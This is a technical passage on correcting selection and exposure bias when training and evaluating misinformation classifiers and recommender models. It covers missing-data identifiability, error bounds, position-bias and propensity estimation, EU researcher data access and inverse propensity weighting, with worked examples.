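p ÷ (1 − p) = (number of dataset cases ÷ number of population cases) × (frequency of x in the dataset ÷ frequency of x in the population)

The last term is the density ratio. The two sample sizes don't change from case to case, so p ÷ (1 − p) is proportional to the density ratio.

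In a simple example, 1,000 posts are drawn from the dataset and 1,000 from the population, and the only feature is whether the author posts every day. Daily posters wrote 60% of the posts in the dataset but 20% of those in the population.

| | Daily posters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the population sample | 20% | 80% |
| Model's output, p | 0.75 | 0.33 |
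| p ÷ (1 − p) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weight that restores the population's mix | 0.33 | 2 |

The model's AUC is 0.70. Daily posters are three times as common in the dataset as in the population, so each of their posts should count a third as much. If the developer used 10,000 cases from the dataset instead of 1,000, the model's odds that a daily poster came from the dataset would rise from 3 to 30, and the developer would have to divide them by ten to get the same density ratio.

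A high AUC doesn't always indicate serious bias, because the model may be detecting a trivial difference, such as how two collection tools format dates. Even a real difference matters only if it affects the misinformation classifier's results. An AUC close to 1 does make weighting difficult, because some kinds of case in the population have almost no counterpart in the dataset, and the few that exist get enormous weights.

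A low AUC is harder to interpret, because the model may be too weak to find a difference, or the difference may lie in something nobody recorded. For example, fact-checkers could pick posts that look just like the rest in length, topic and author but are far more often false. The AUC would be 0.5, yet a classifier trained on those posts would still greatly overestimate how common misinformation is.

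### Why the observed data can't settle the question

No statistical test can determine from the observed data alone whether data are missing at random. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which data are missing not at random, a model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data exactly as well.

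Suppose fact-checkers have labelled 100 of 1,000 posts with identical recorded features and found 60 of those 100 false. Two very different explanations fit these figures.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled posts | 60 false, 40 true | 60 false, 40 true |
| Unlabelled posts | 540 false, 360 true | 90 false, 810 true |
| False posts that fact-checkers labelled | 10% | 40% |
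| True posts that fact-checkers labelled | 10% | 4.7% |
| Share of all posts that are false | 60% | 15% |

In both cases, an analyst sees 60 posts labelled false, 40 labelled true and 900 unlabelled. The explanations differ in how many of the unlabelled posts are false, which nobody has observed. The percentages in the table follow from that number.

The general argument uses the same idea. Let x be a post's recorded features, let y be whether it is false, and let r be 1 if it has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of any combination is:

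P(x, y, r) = P(x, r) × P(y | x, r)

The data show how common each combination of x and r is, and how often labelled posts with given features are false, which is P(y | x, r = 1). They contain no information about P(y | x, r = 0), the same proportion among unlabelled posts, so any value for it comes from the model's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues' counterpart replaces this unseen proportion with the one for labelled posts and keeps the rest of the model. The labels are then missing at random, and the fit to the observed data is unchanged. When several values can be missing in different combinations, the replacement is more complicated, but the result still holds.

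More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) builds on this result and notes that any statistic calculated from the observed data has the same distribution under a model and its counterpart, whatever the sample size.

Researchers have nevertheless published tests of whether data are missing at random. Molenberghs and colleagues explain that these tests assume a particular alternative model is correct. A model with enough extra assumptions can also conflict with the data. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two yes-or-no variables, either of which may be missing. An analyst can observe nine kinds of record: four when both values are present, two when only the first is, two when only the second is, and one when neither is. Since the nine proportions add up to 1, eight can vary freely. The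 paper's models have only seven parameters, so they can't match every possible set of proportions.

If the data contradict such a model, at least one of its assumptions is wrong. This test can rule out a specific account of how posts go missing, but it can't show that labels in general are missing at random. To show that, a developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as verdicts on some of the unlabelled posts.

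### Calculating bounds on the error

Even without outside information, a developer can calculate the lowest and highest error rates a classifier could have on all posts. If fact-checkers have labelled a share s of posts and the classifier gets a share e of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least s × e, if it makes no mistakes on unlabelled posts, and at most s × e + (1 − s), if it gets every unlabelled post wrong.

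If 5% of posts are labelled and the classifier is wrong on 10% of those, its overall error rate lies between 0.5% and 95.5%. This range is always as wide as the share of posts without a label, 1 − s. Testing the classifier on a larger share of posts narrows the range, but improving its accuracy on the labelled posts only moves it. Li and Gao could label only 2.2% of their election posts, so the range for a classifier tested on those labels would be almost 98 percentage points wide.

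A range this wide is rarely useful, but it shows how much of an accuracy claim depends on assumptions. The developer can openly state an assumption, such as that the error rate on unlabelled posts differs from the rate on labelled ones by at most d percentage points, and see what it implies.

| Largest assumed difference, d | Lowest overall error rate | Highest overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10% | 10% |
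| 5 points | 5.25% | 14.75% |
| 10 points | 0.5% | 19.5% |
| 20 points | 0.5% | 29% |
| No limit | 0.5% | 95.5% |

Researchers who report ordinary accuracy figures as if labelled posts were typical are assuming the case in the first row. The lower bound is 0.5% because the error rate on unlabelled posts can't be negative.

This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means checking how a conclusion changes with an assumption that can't be tested with the data. A developer can also start from the highest overall error rate a platform would accept and calculate the highest acceptable error rate on unlabelled posts. If the overall maximum is 15%, the maximum for unlabelled posts is 15.3%, because 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 15.3% is about 15%. People who know how the fact-checkers choose posts can then discuss whether 15.3% is plausible. The limit is still a judgement, and a developer who picks a small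 d to get a narrow range learns nothing new about the classifier.

Checking a random sample of the unlabelled posts is much more effective. If fact-checkers reviewed 200 of them and found that the classifier had misjudged 30, its estimated error rate on unlabelled posts would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 21%. The overall error rate would then lie between about 11% and 20%, a range of about nine percentage points instead of 95, however many unlabelled posts there were.

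This works only if the sample is random and the fact-checkers reach a verdict on nearly every post in it. If they set aside 40 of the 200 as too unclear to judge, those 40 would still have no label, and the developer would need bounds for them too. Rare errors are also hard to measure this way. If 1% of unlabelled posts were false, a sample of 200 would contain about two false posts, too few for a useful estimate of how many the classifier misses.

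### What researchers can get under EU law

Most of these methods need data that only the platforms hold. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. As Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains, researchers who meet certain conditions can apply directly to a company for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12). For other data, they need approval from a national regulator under Article 40(4). Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, handles most of the large platforms.

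The public route gives researchers posts and, for some platforms, view counts, but not information about who saw each post. Its results have been uneven. SIMODS asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, which would have suited the classifier comparison described above, but only LinkedIn provided one. X rejected the project's first application in January 2025, according to PPC Land. The European Commission has since fined X as part of enforcing researchers' access to public data.

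Article 40(4) does cover records of exposure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out how this route works, gives "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" as an example of data that researchers can request. Other examples are recommendation data, records of moderated content and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. Exposure histories would show which posts users saw without reacting, and moderation records could show which posts a platform had demoted.

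The list appears in the regulation's introductory recitals and doesn't guarantee access to any particular data. Applicants must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. They must also belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so a company couldn't use this route to improve a detector it sells. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform can ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data. Commercial concerns alone don't justify an automatic refusal. The regulator may require researchers to work in a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data.

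The rules took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had yet to approve any in mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

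Researchers also have to work out which data to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these as superficial so far. Researchers can request data that the catalogues don't list, but it is hard to justify a request for a record without knowing whether it exists or how the platform stores it. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

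In February 2026, the British regulator Ofcom ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide figures that included how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demand in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The figures will go to Ofcom, not to researchers, and totals of this kind wouldn't show which users saw which posts.

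## Estimating the probability that a user saw a post

Inverse propensity weighting requires the probability that each user saw each post in the data. A platform can often calculate or measure this from its own records. Outside researchers usually have only a list of shares, so they have to infer exposure from how popular a story was, whom people follow or what they shared before.

### Propensities from the ranking policy

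Propensities are easiest to estimate when the ranker makes random choices with known probabilities. If the software picks one of 20 posts at random for a slot in the feed, each post has a propensity of 0.05 for that slot. Most rankers sort posts by score instead, so a user with a given history would always get the same feed. Each propensity is then 1 or 0, and weighting can't correct for the absence of posts with a propensity of 0.

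Kuaishou's experiment with random videos comes close to the easy case, but *When Category Means Move* (2026) notes that the probability of an insertion is undisclosed. That probability is the same for any two inserted videos, so it cancels out when analysts compare them, but it matters when they combine random insertions and ordinary recommendations in one weighted dataset. The data also lack each video's position in the list, so analysts can't work out how position affected viewing.

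A platform's own analysts should have fewer gaps in their data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that a platform has access to every variable behind its past recommendations, because its software used them. In principle, the platform can therefore avoid confounding, which occurs when something affects both whether a user sees a post and how they react to it, and so distorts the measured relationship between the two.

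This argument applies only to what the recommender showed. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared clicks on a news service with its logged recommendations. Of the 11,440 clicks that had a comparable recommendation list from the same day, only 11.29% were on articles in that list. Most clicks came through other routes, such as headlines and category pages. A propensity calculated from the recommendation log alone would be far too low for many of the articles these readers opened.

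### Measuring the effect of position

A platform may deliver 30 posts to a user who leaves after the third. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic posts on the social network Bluesky, found that likes and reposts depended strongly on how high a post appeared. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for one-off jobs, the chance that a user marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about ten percentage points between position 1 and position 16. Part of such a fall comes from the items themselves, because rankers put the most promising ones first.

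The position-based model separates the two influences:

P(reaction) = p_k × r

Here p_k is the probability that the user looks at position k, and r is the probability that the user reacts after looking. To get a post's exposure propensity, multiply the probability that the post appears in each position by p_k, then add the results. If a post has a 20% chance of appearing in position 1, where everyone looks, and a 50% chance of appearing in position 5, where 40% of users look, its propensity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

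*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) proposed estimating p_k for search results by swapping items between positions. Suppose a platform moves a random selection of posts from position 1 to position 5, and 6% of users react to the posts that stayed while 2.4% react to those that moved. The two groups are equally appealing on average, so users are 2.4 / 6 = 0.4 times as likely to look at position 5 as at position 1. If the posts that normally appear in position 5 are half as appealing, only 1.2% of users react to them. Comparing these posts with those in position 1 would give a ratio of 0.2, which is too low because it includes the difference in appeal.

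Swaps give only relative propensities. They can show, for example, that users look at the fifth position 40% as often as the first, but not how often they look at the first. This is enough for many training methods, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which model fits best.

Random swaps also make the feed worse. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, avoided them by using logs from several rankers. If one ranker puts a post in position 1 and another puts the same post in position 5, the choice of ranker has the same effect as a swap. Say the first ranker handled 9,000 requests and the post got 540 clicks, while the second handled 1,000 requests and the post got 24. Dividing clicks by requests gives click rates of 6% and 2.4%, again a ratio of 0.4.

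This works only if the choice of ranker doesn't depend on the user or the request. A/B tests normally meet this condition because they assign users at random. Logs from an old ranker and its replacement meet it only if the users and their interests changed little in between. In tests on Google Drive's search and a search engine for scientific papers, the method gave better propensity estimates than earlier methods did. Researchers can request records of A/B tests under the EU's data-access rules, so an outside team could in principle apply the method to a social media feed.

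Using a single set of position probabilities assumes that everyone scrolls equally far. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) lets these probabilities vary with context. This would matter for misinformation if the people who see most of it are heavy users who scroll further, because average probabilities would underestimate their exposure to low-ranked posts.

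### Separating position from appeal with a model

Many companies fit a model to ordinary clicks instead of relying on swaps. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) studied the two-tower model, a popular design that scores an item's relevance and its position separately. The sum of the two scores is the log-odds of a click, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a click to the probability of no click.

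Suppose post A appears only in position 1, where its log-odds of a click are −3 (a click rate of 4.7%), and post B appears only in position 2, where its log-odds are −4 (1.8%). At least two explanations fit these figures exactly.

| | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 | Score for post A | Score for post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the posts differ | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Only the positions differ | 0 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

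Collecting more clicks of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. But if the platform also shows post B in position 1 and its click rate rises to 4.7%, only the second explanation fits.

The model can compare positions even if no single post appears in all of them. For example, if one post appears in positions 1 and 2, and another in positions 2 and 3, the model can compare all three. Hager and colleagues proved that different posts with similar features can link positions almost as well as the same post can, provided that the relevance score changes smoothly with those features.

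They also investigated why, in earlier research, models became worse as the ranker that produced their training clicks became better. They found that a good ranker causes no bias if the model describes users' behaviour exactly. If it doesn't, and its errors are related to where the ranker places items, the ranking can amplify those errors. A misinformation researcher could have this problem with a model that has no measure of outrage. If outrageous posts keep appearing at the top, the model may attribute their extra reactions to the position and overestimate how many people look there.

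Even when researchers know exactly what a user saw, whether the user engages with a post can depend on the other posts on display. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) uses models that account for these alternatives. In one example, a user offered two items picks the less attractive one 11.9% of the time. Adding a third item lowers that figure to 9.0% under one common model and 5.3% under another, although the user still sees that less attractive item and likes it as much as before.

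Krause and Oosterhuis developed a method that learns the pattern of competition from the data instead of assuming one, and it recovered the right pattern in synthetic datasets. Applying the method to a social media feed would require a somewhat different model, because users can share several posts or none. It would also require a log of which posts appeared together, which a list of shares doesn't provide.

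### Three estimators based on shares

Researchers outside a platform can sometimes observe a post's position in a feed. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) proposes comparing near-identical posts by different authors in the same snapshot of a Bluesky feed, which would show whether a post's rank depends on who wrote it. But most misinformation datasets don't include feed positions.

Cheng and colleagues worked with records of which users shared which fake stories. They proposed three formulas for the exposure propensity θ of story i and used them to train a model of sharing behaviour.

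Popularity: θ_i = (n_i ÷ n_max)^0.5

Followers: θ_i = (f_i ÷ f_max)^0.5

Content: θ_i = σ(e_i)

In the popularity formula, n_i is the number of users who shared the story and n_max is the number who shared the most popular one. In the follower formula, f_i is the total number of followers those users have, and f_max is the largest such total for any story. In the content formula, e_i is a neural network's representation of the story's content, and the function σ converts it into a value between 0 and 1. The network learns this value while the sharing model trains.

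The exponent of 0.5 takes the square root of a story's relative popularity, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If 10,000 users shared the top story and 100 shared another, the second story's relative popularity is 0.01, but its propensity is 0.1. Each share of the second story then counts 10 times instead of 100. The most popular story always gets a propensity of 1, as if every user had seen it.

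The popularity and follower formulas can rank stories in opposite orders. Suppose ten accounts share one story and 100 accounts share another. Each of the ten has 10,000 followers, and each of the 100 has 100 followers. If these are the only two stories, their popularity propensities are 0.32 and 1, while their follower propensities are 1 and 0.32.

As written, all three formulas give values that vary by story but not by user. Cheng and colleagues call the follower version "user-news-based" and label it with both a user and a story, but it adds up the followers of everyone who shared the story, so the result is the same for every user. They explain the formula by saying that popular, active users are more likely to encounter fake news, but it measures the story's potential audience.

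None of these formulas can therefore correct for differences in exposure between groups of users. In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 10% of another saw a story, and the groups shared it 40 and 20 times. Dividing both counts by the average propensity, 0.45, gives 89 and 44 instead of the correct 50 and 200, so the first group still looks twice as likely to share the story. To correct for this, a formula would need to include something about the user, such as how often that person opens the app or which sharers they follow.

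### Why the number of shares can't reveal exposure

Estimating a propensity from shares is difficult, even for a whole population. The example below compares a story that reaches few people but interests many of them with a widely seen story that interests few.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who see the story | 10% | 40% |
| Users who would share it on seeing it | 40% | 10% |
| Users who share it | 4% | 4% |
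| Popularity propensity, if 16% of users shared the top story | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated interest (users who share it ÷ propensity) | 8% | 8% |

The popularity formula gives both stories a propensity of 0.5 because they have the same number of shares. After the correction they appear equally interesting, although people who see story A are four times as likely to share it.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different values of the unknown quantities produce the same data. The 4% is the product of exposure and interest, so exposure to either story could be anything from 4%, if everyone who saw it shared it, to 100%.

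Popularity also reflects the interest that the analyst is trying to measure. Suppose two stories reach the same number of people, but one is four times as appealing and so gets four times as many shares. Its popularity propensity is twice as high, because the propensity is the square root of popularity. Dividing shares by propensity then makes its estimated interest only twice as high instead of four times, even though the stories had equal exposure and needed no correction.

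A count of the people who saw each story would solve the problem in the table. If 1,000 of 10,000 users saw story A and 400 of them shared it, its propensity is 0.1 and its interest is 40%. Public view counts come close, but they may include repeat views by the same person. They also give only an average for each story, so they can't show whether exposure differed between groups.

Showing both stories to randomly chosen users would measure interest directly, since 40% would share story A and 10% would share story B. A survey could also estimate interest, but people may not do what they say.

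From an A/B test that changes a story's exposure, an analyst can estimate only the ratio between the two exposure probabilities. Suppose 4% of users pass on story A, and a test doubles the share who see it. The share who pass it on should then rise to 8%, whether exposure rose from 10% to 20% or from 30% to 60%. To turn such ratios into probabilities, the analyst needs one known level of exposure, such as a position that every user sees.

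### Inferring exposure from who follows whom

*Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* describes an exposure score for each user, based on the accounts they follow. Each public figure or organisation has a falsity score between 0 and 1, derived from PolitiFact's verdicts, and a user's exposure score is the average for all those the user follows. Because the score depends on whom users follow, not what they share, researchers can calculate it even for users who never post.

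*Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) used the follower lists of people who tweeted links to 139 popular news articles to estimate who saw each article. The study covered 139,734 tweets from late 2019 to early 2020. Twitter didn't release data on who saw a tweet, so the study counted every follower as exposed. It gave each follower a random delay before exposure, averaging about two hours, and used the earliest exposure for anyone who followed several sharers.

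Tokita and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on exposure and acknowledge that not every follower sees every tweet. It is an upper bound only for exposure through followed accounts. Some people in their data retweeted an article without following anyone known to have tweeted it earlier, so some exposure came by other routes.

In their data, the choice of proxy changes which articles seem to have had more exposure. By tweet count, the false or misleading articles seem to have had slightly more, since the 37 of them averaged about 1,225 tweets each and the 102 true ones about 926. By follower count, the true articles had almost 11 times as much, averaging 4.8 million potential exposures each compared with about 450,000 for the false ones. This is because the accounts that shared true articles generally had far more followers.

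Counting every follower as exposed doesn't produce a usable propensity. It gives followers a propensity of 1, so their shares keep their original weight, and everyone else a propensity of 0, which can't serve as a divisor. A simple improvement is to assume that a user sees each followed account's post with some probability c. For someone who follows m accounts that shared the story, the propensity is:

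θ = 1 − (1 − c)^m

Suppose each sharer a user follows gives that user an independent chance c of seeing the post. If c is 0.1, a user who follows one sharer has a propensity, or probability of having seen the post, of 0.1, and a user who follows five has a propensity of 0.41. c has to be estimated from data other than the list of shares, such as a browser panel. It will also vary, because ranked feeds favour some accounts and some people open the app more often.

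### When similarity looks like an effect of exposure

*Beyond the "Truth"* (Casanova and Alvarez, 2026) reconstructs which users were exposed to election rumours on Truth Social, the platform owned by Donald Trump's media company, during the 2024 US election. Casanova and Alvarez collected nearly 15 million posts from about 190,000 users and labelled the posts that repeated any of five kinds of rumour. They counted a user as exposed if a connected account posted or reposted a rumour, and found 51,815 users with at least one exposure.

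The reconstruction is incomplete because Casanova and Alvarez collected at most 20 followers and 20 followed accounts for each user, to keep the crawl from concentrating on a few large accounts. If someone follows 200 accounts, ten of which shared a rumour, a random 20 would include only one of those ten on average. Other accounts' follower lists could recover some of the missing links, but the data would still tend to undercount exposures for users who follow many people.

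The method can also record exposures that never happened. The number of users drops sharply between 29 and 30 exposures because Trump had posted exactly 29 rumours. Many users seem to have a count of 29 because of their link to Trump's account, whether or not they saw all 29 posts.

Casanova and Alvarez found that users with more exposures to a rumour were more likely to have shared it. They concluded that each exposure makes sharing more likely, in line with psychological research showing that repetition makes false statements seem truer. But their curve shows the cumulative proportion of users who had shared by a given exposure, which would normally rise even if repetition had no effect. If every exposure carried the same 1% chance of a share, 1% of users would have shared after one exposure and 9.6% after ten. Casanova and Alvarez report an increase of "nearly 10%" after ten or more. To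 test for an effect of repetition, they would need the chance of sharing at each exposure among users who hadn't yet shared.

Even that test could mislead, because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily). Suppose 20% of committed partisans and 2% of other users share a rumour, however many times they see it. Partisans follow other partisans, so they see it more often.

| | Users with one exposure | Users with five exposures |
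|---|---|---|
| Committed partisans | 10% | 60% |
| Other users | 90% | 40% |
| Users who share the rumour | 3.8% | 12.8% |

The users with five exposures are more than three times as likely to share the rumour, but only because more of them are partisans. This could happen even on a platform as politically uniform as Truth Social, since its conservative users can still differ in how committed they are.

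Confusing exposure with interest can also bias a propensity estimate. An analyst who assumed that the higher sharing rate came entirely from greater exposure would give the second group a propensity 3.4 times the first group's. Weighting would then make the groups look equally interested when they are not. Comparing users who had shared similar material before the rumour appeared would reduce the problem, as long as their past behaviour reflects how committed they are. Randomly varying who sees the rumour would remove it.

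### A model of exposure and engagement on Italian Twitter

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) estimates each user's exposure from past retweets. Its six-parameter Exposure-Engagement model describes how ordinary users retweet "leaders" (politicians, parties and news outlets).

| Parameter | What it controls |
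|---|---|
| a | How many more posts a user sees for each retweet they made in the previous month |
| b | How many posts every user sees regardless of past activity |
| α | How far exposure depends on the most similar users |
| β | How far those users' favourite leaders dominate the feed |
| γ | How much a leader gains exposure by posting more often |
| δ | How closely the chance of a retweet follows past behaviour |

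The model first estimates how many leaders' posts a user saw in a month:

posts seen = a × retweets in the previous month + b

It then divides these views among the leaders, according to how often each leader posted and what similar users had retweeted. Two users are similar if they retweeted the same leaders in similar proportions. Finally, it estimates the chance that the user retweets a leader's post on seeing it:

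chance of a retweet = (retweets of that leader in the previous month ÷ the leader's posts in that month)^δ

If a is 5 and b is 100, the model estimates that a user who made 30 retweets last month sees 5 × 30 + 100 = 250 posts this month. If one leader's posts make up 4% of those, the user sees ten of them. Last month the user retweeted six of the leader's 150 posts, or 4%. With a δ of 0.5, the chance that the user retweets each post they see from that leader is the square root of 0.04, or 20%, so the model predicts two retweets.

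Pisani and colleagues fitted the model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, choosing new parameter values for each of 55 months. They compared its error with that of a simple forecast that repeated the previous month's retweets. The model had the lower error in every month except March 2020, when COVID-19 abruptly changed people's behavior.

They also simulated retweets with the fitted model and compared three monthly measures of the simulated retweets with the same measures of the real ones. The correlation was 0.86 for the average number of retweets per user, 0.85 for how widely users spread their retweets among leaders, and 0.61 for segregation, the extent to which the leaders' audiences formed separate communities.

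These figures test how well the model accounts for retweets, not how well it estimates exposure. Pisani and colleagues had no view counts and note that viewing "leaves no direct traces" in their data. The model gives two users with the same retweet history the same exposure estimates, even if one spends an hour a day on Twitter and the other five minutes.

The formula for the chance of a retweet also reintroduces the identification problem, because it divides a user's retweets by all the posts the leader published rather than by those the user saw. A user who saw 10% of a leader's posts and retweeted 40% of those would have retweeted 4% of the total, as would a user who saw 40% and retweeted 10%. The model would give both users the same chance of retweeting a post they see, although the true chances differ fourfold. The model can separate exposure from engagement only because it assumes a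 particular formula for each.

Pisani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations systematically underestimate the number of retweets and how widely users spread them, and overestimate segregation. Simulated month-to-month differences in this spread are only about half their real size. A likely cause is that the model gives users no chance of retweeting a leader they didn't retweet the previous month, so simulated users can drop leaders but never take up new ones. The rule also treats a month without retweets of a leader as a lack of interest, when the user may not have seen the leader's posts.

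The data also cover only the most active users. Pisani and colleagues kept only people who had retweeted the leaders at least once in every month of a calendar year, which reduced the number of users per month from between about 60,000 and 370,000 to between 7,393 and 9,432. Estimates from these users may not apply to occasional users, for whom missing exposures are probably a bigger problem.

Pisani and colleagues built the model to compare possible changes to a platform, and it may be more reliable for that than for weighting individual shares. If a platform released view counts for even a sample of these users, researchers could directly check the estimated number of posts seen.

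### When something unrecorded affects exposure

An estimate can be right on average for users with the same recorded features and still give the wrong correction. Suppose 1,000 users have the same recorded features, but half are worried about vaccines. The worried users search for information about vaccines, so 80% of them see a false story about vaccines, and 20% of those who see it share it. Of the other users, 20% see the story, and 5% of those who see it share it.

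| | Worried users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Exposure propensity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Recorded shares | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Shares if everyone had seen the story | 100 | 25 | 125 |

An analyst who can't tell the groups apart would correctly estimate an average propensity of 0.5, and weighting would turn the 85 shares into 170, when the true figure is 125. More generally, if a hidden factor affects both exposure and the user's response, the weighted estimate is biased even when the propensity is exactly right given the recorded features. *PUID* (Li, 2026) describes this result, which comes from earlier research on recommender systems.

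One response is a sensitivity analysis that assumes a limit on how far the true propensity can be from the estimated one. A common version sets the limit on the odds of exposure. If the true odds can be up to Γ times higher or lower than the estimated odds, the correct weight for an estimated propensity p lies between these values:

lowest weight = 1 + (1/p − 1) ÷ Γ

highest weight = 1 + (1/p − 1) × Γ

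With p = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the weight can be anywhere from 1.25 to 5. If each share's weight can vary freely within that range, the 85 shares represent between 106 and 425. This range includes the true total of 125 but is too wide to be very useful. A smaller Γ would narrow it, but in this example the range of weights would then exclude some users' true weights, because their true odds differ from the estimated odds by a factor of exactly four.

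Researchers can't determine the right value of Γ from the data. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of such methods, which work only if the true propensities lie within the assumed bounds.

Earlier methods used one value of Γ for every user and item. Li argues that this is too cautious for users with detailed profiles and not cautious enough for users the platform knows little about. PUID sets a separate limit for each pair of user and item, based on how well the recorded features predict exposure. If the features predict exposure almost perfectly, a hidden factor has little left to explain, so the limit is tight. The method then trains the recommender to perform well under the worst weights within those limits. It outperformed earlier methods on three recommendation datasets.

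This still rests on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Exposure can be hard to predict because a hidden factor influences it, or because it is partly random. KuaiRand's inserted videos are unpredictable by design, but no hidden factor affects which ones a user receives. An analyst who judged by unpredictability alone would allow for a large bias where there was none. The analyst could also allow for too little bias if a small unexplained part of exposure is strongly related to the user's interest.

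Other methods use a small amount of randomised data to adjust propensities estimated from ordinary logs. Li points out that such data are expensive to collect and sometimes raise ethical problems. In the vaccine example, showing the story to 200 randomly chosen users would produce about 25 shares, or 12.5%. Applying that rate to all 1,000 users gives the correct total of 125, and the analyst doesn't need to know who was worried. With so few shares, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86 to 178, so the analyst would need a larger random sample to rule out the incorrect estimate of 170.

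## Training a model with inverse propensity weights

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Developers usually average the loss over the recorded cases, so the posts a platform shows most often have the most influence. Inverse propensity weighting changes this average so that its expected value equals the average loss over all cases, including unrecorded ones.

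### Why the weights work on average

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) took the method from survey sampling and causal inference and applied it to recommender data. The paper likens showing someone an item to giving a patient a treatment.

Suppose there are N pairs of a user and an item. For each pair, e is the model's error, O is 1 if the data contain the user's response and 0 if they don't, and p is the probability that O is 1. The weighted loss is:

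weighted loss = (1/N) × sum of (O × e ÷ p)

The average value of O is p, so the expected contribution of each pair is p × e ÷ p = e. The expected total is therefore the average of e over all N pairs. This makes the estimate unbiased, which means that it can be too high or too low in any one dataset but is right on average.

This result depends on three conditions. First, the propensities must be correct. If a pair's true propensity is 0.1 and the developer uses 0.2, the pair contributes only half its error on average. Second, no propensity can be zero. Third, among pairs with the same estimated propensity, exposure must be independent of the user's interest.

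Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings. They used a model to fill in the gaps in a partial set of ratings, treated the completed set as the truth, and then hid 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones. One set of predictions wrongly changed some one-star ratings to five stars, and another changed some four-star ratings to five. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. Unweighted averages over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. The weighted averages matched the true errors.

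They also trained models on real ratings and tested them on items chosen at random. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 on the Yahoo! R3 music data and from 1.202 to 1.093 on the Coat shopping data. For Yahoo, they let the propensity depend on the rating itself and estimated it from 5% of the random test ratings. The larger gain therefore relied on a small random sample, which misinformation researchers rarely have.

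### When the data contain only shares

A ratings dataset shows which ratings are missing, but when an engagement log records no share, the user may have seen the story and not shared it, or may never have seen it. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to count each user-story pair Y/θ times as an example of interest and 1 − Y/θ times as an example of no interest. As before, Y is 1 if the user shared the story, and θ is the exposure propensity.

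Suppose 10% of 100 users see a story, and 20% of the 100 would share it if they saw it. On average, two users share it. Each of these two counts 10 times as interested and −9 times as not interested, and the other 98 users each count once as not interested. The totals are 20 interested users and 98 − 18 = 80 uninterested ones, which is correct.

If a platform targets users, θ has to be the probability that an interested user saw the story. In the earlier example, a platform showed a story to the 100 of 1,000 users it thought most likely to share it. Of those 100, 20 shared it, and 38 of the 1,000 would have shared it if everyone had seen it. θ is therefore 20/38, or about 0.53, rather than the overall propensity of 0.1. The engagement log doesn't show how many of the other 900 users were interested, so an analyst can't calculate the 0.53 from it.

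### The pairwise loss

Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to the sharing of fake news. Their model gives each user a score for each story and learns from pairs of stories, i and j. If the user is interested in i but not in j, story i should get the higher score. The loss for one pair is:

ℓ = −ln σ(score of i − score of j)

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if story i scores 2 points higher than story j, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

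Ideally, each pair would count in proportion to γ_i(1 − γ_j), the probability that the user is interested in i and not in j. Since nobody observes interest, Cheng and colleagues estimate the loss for the pair as:

(Y_i ÷ θ_i) × (1 − Y_j ÷ θ_j) × ℓ

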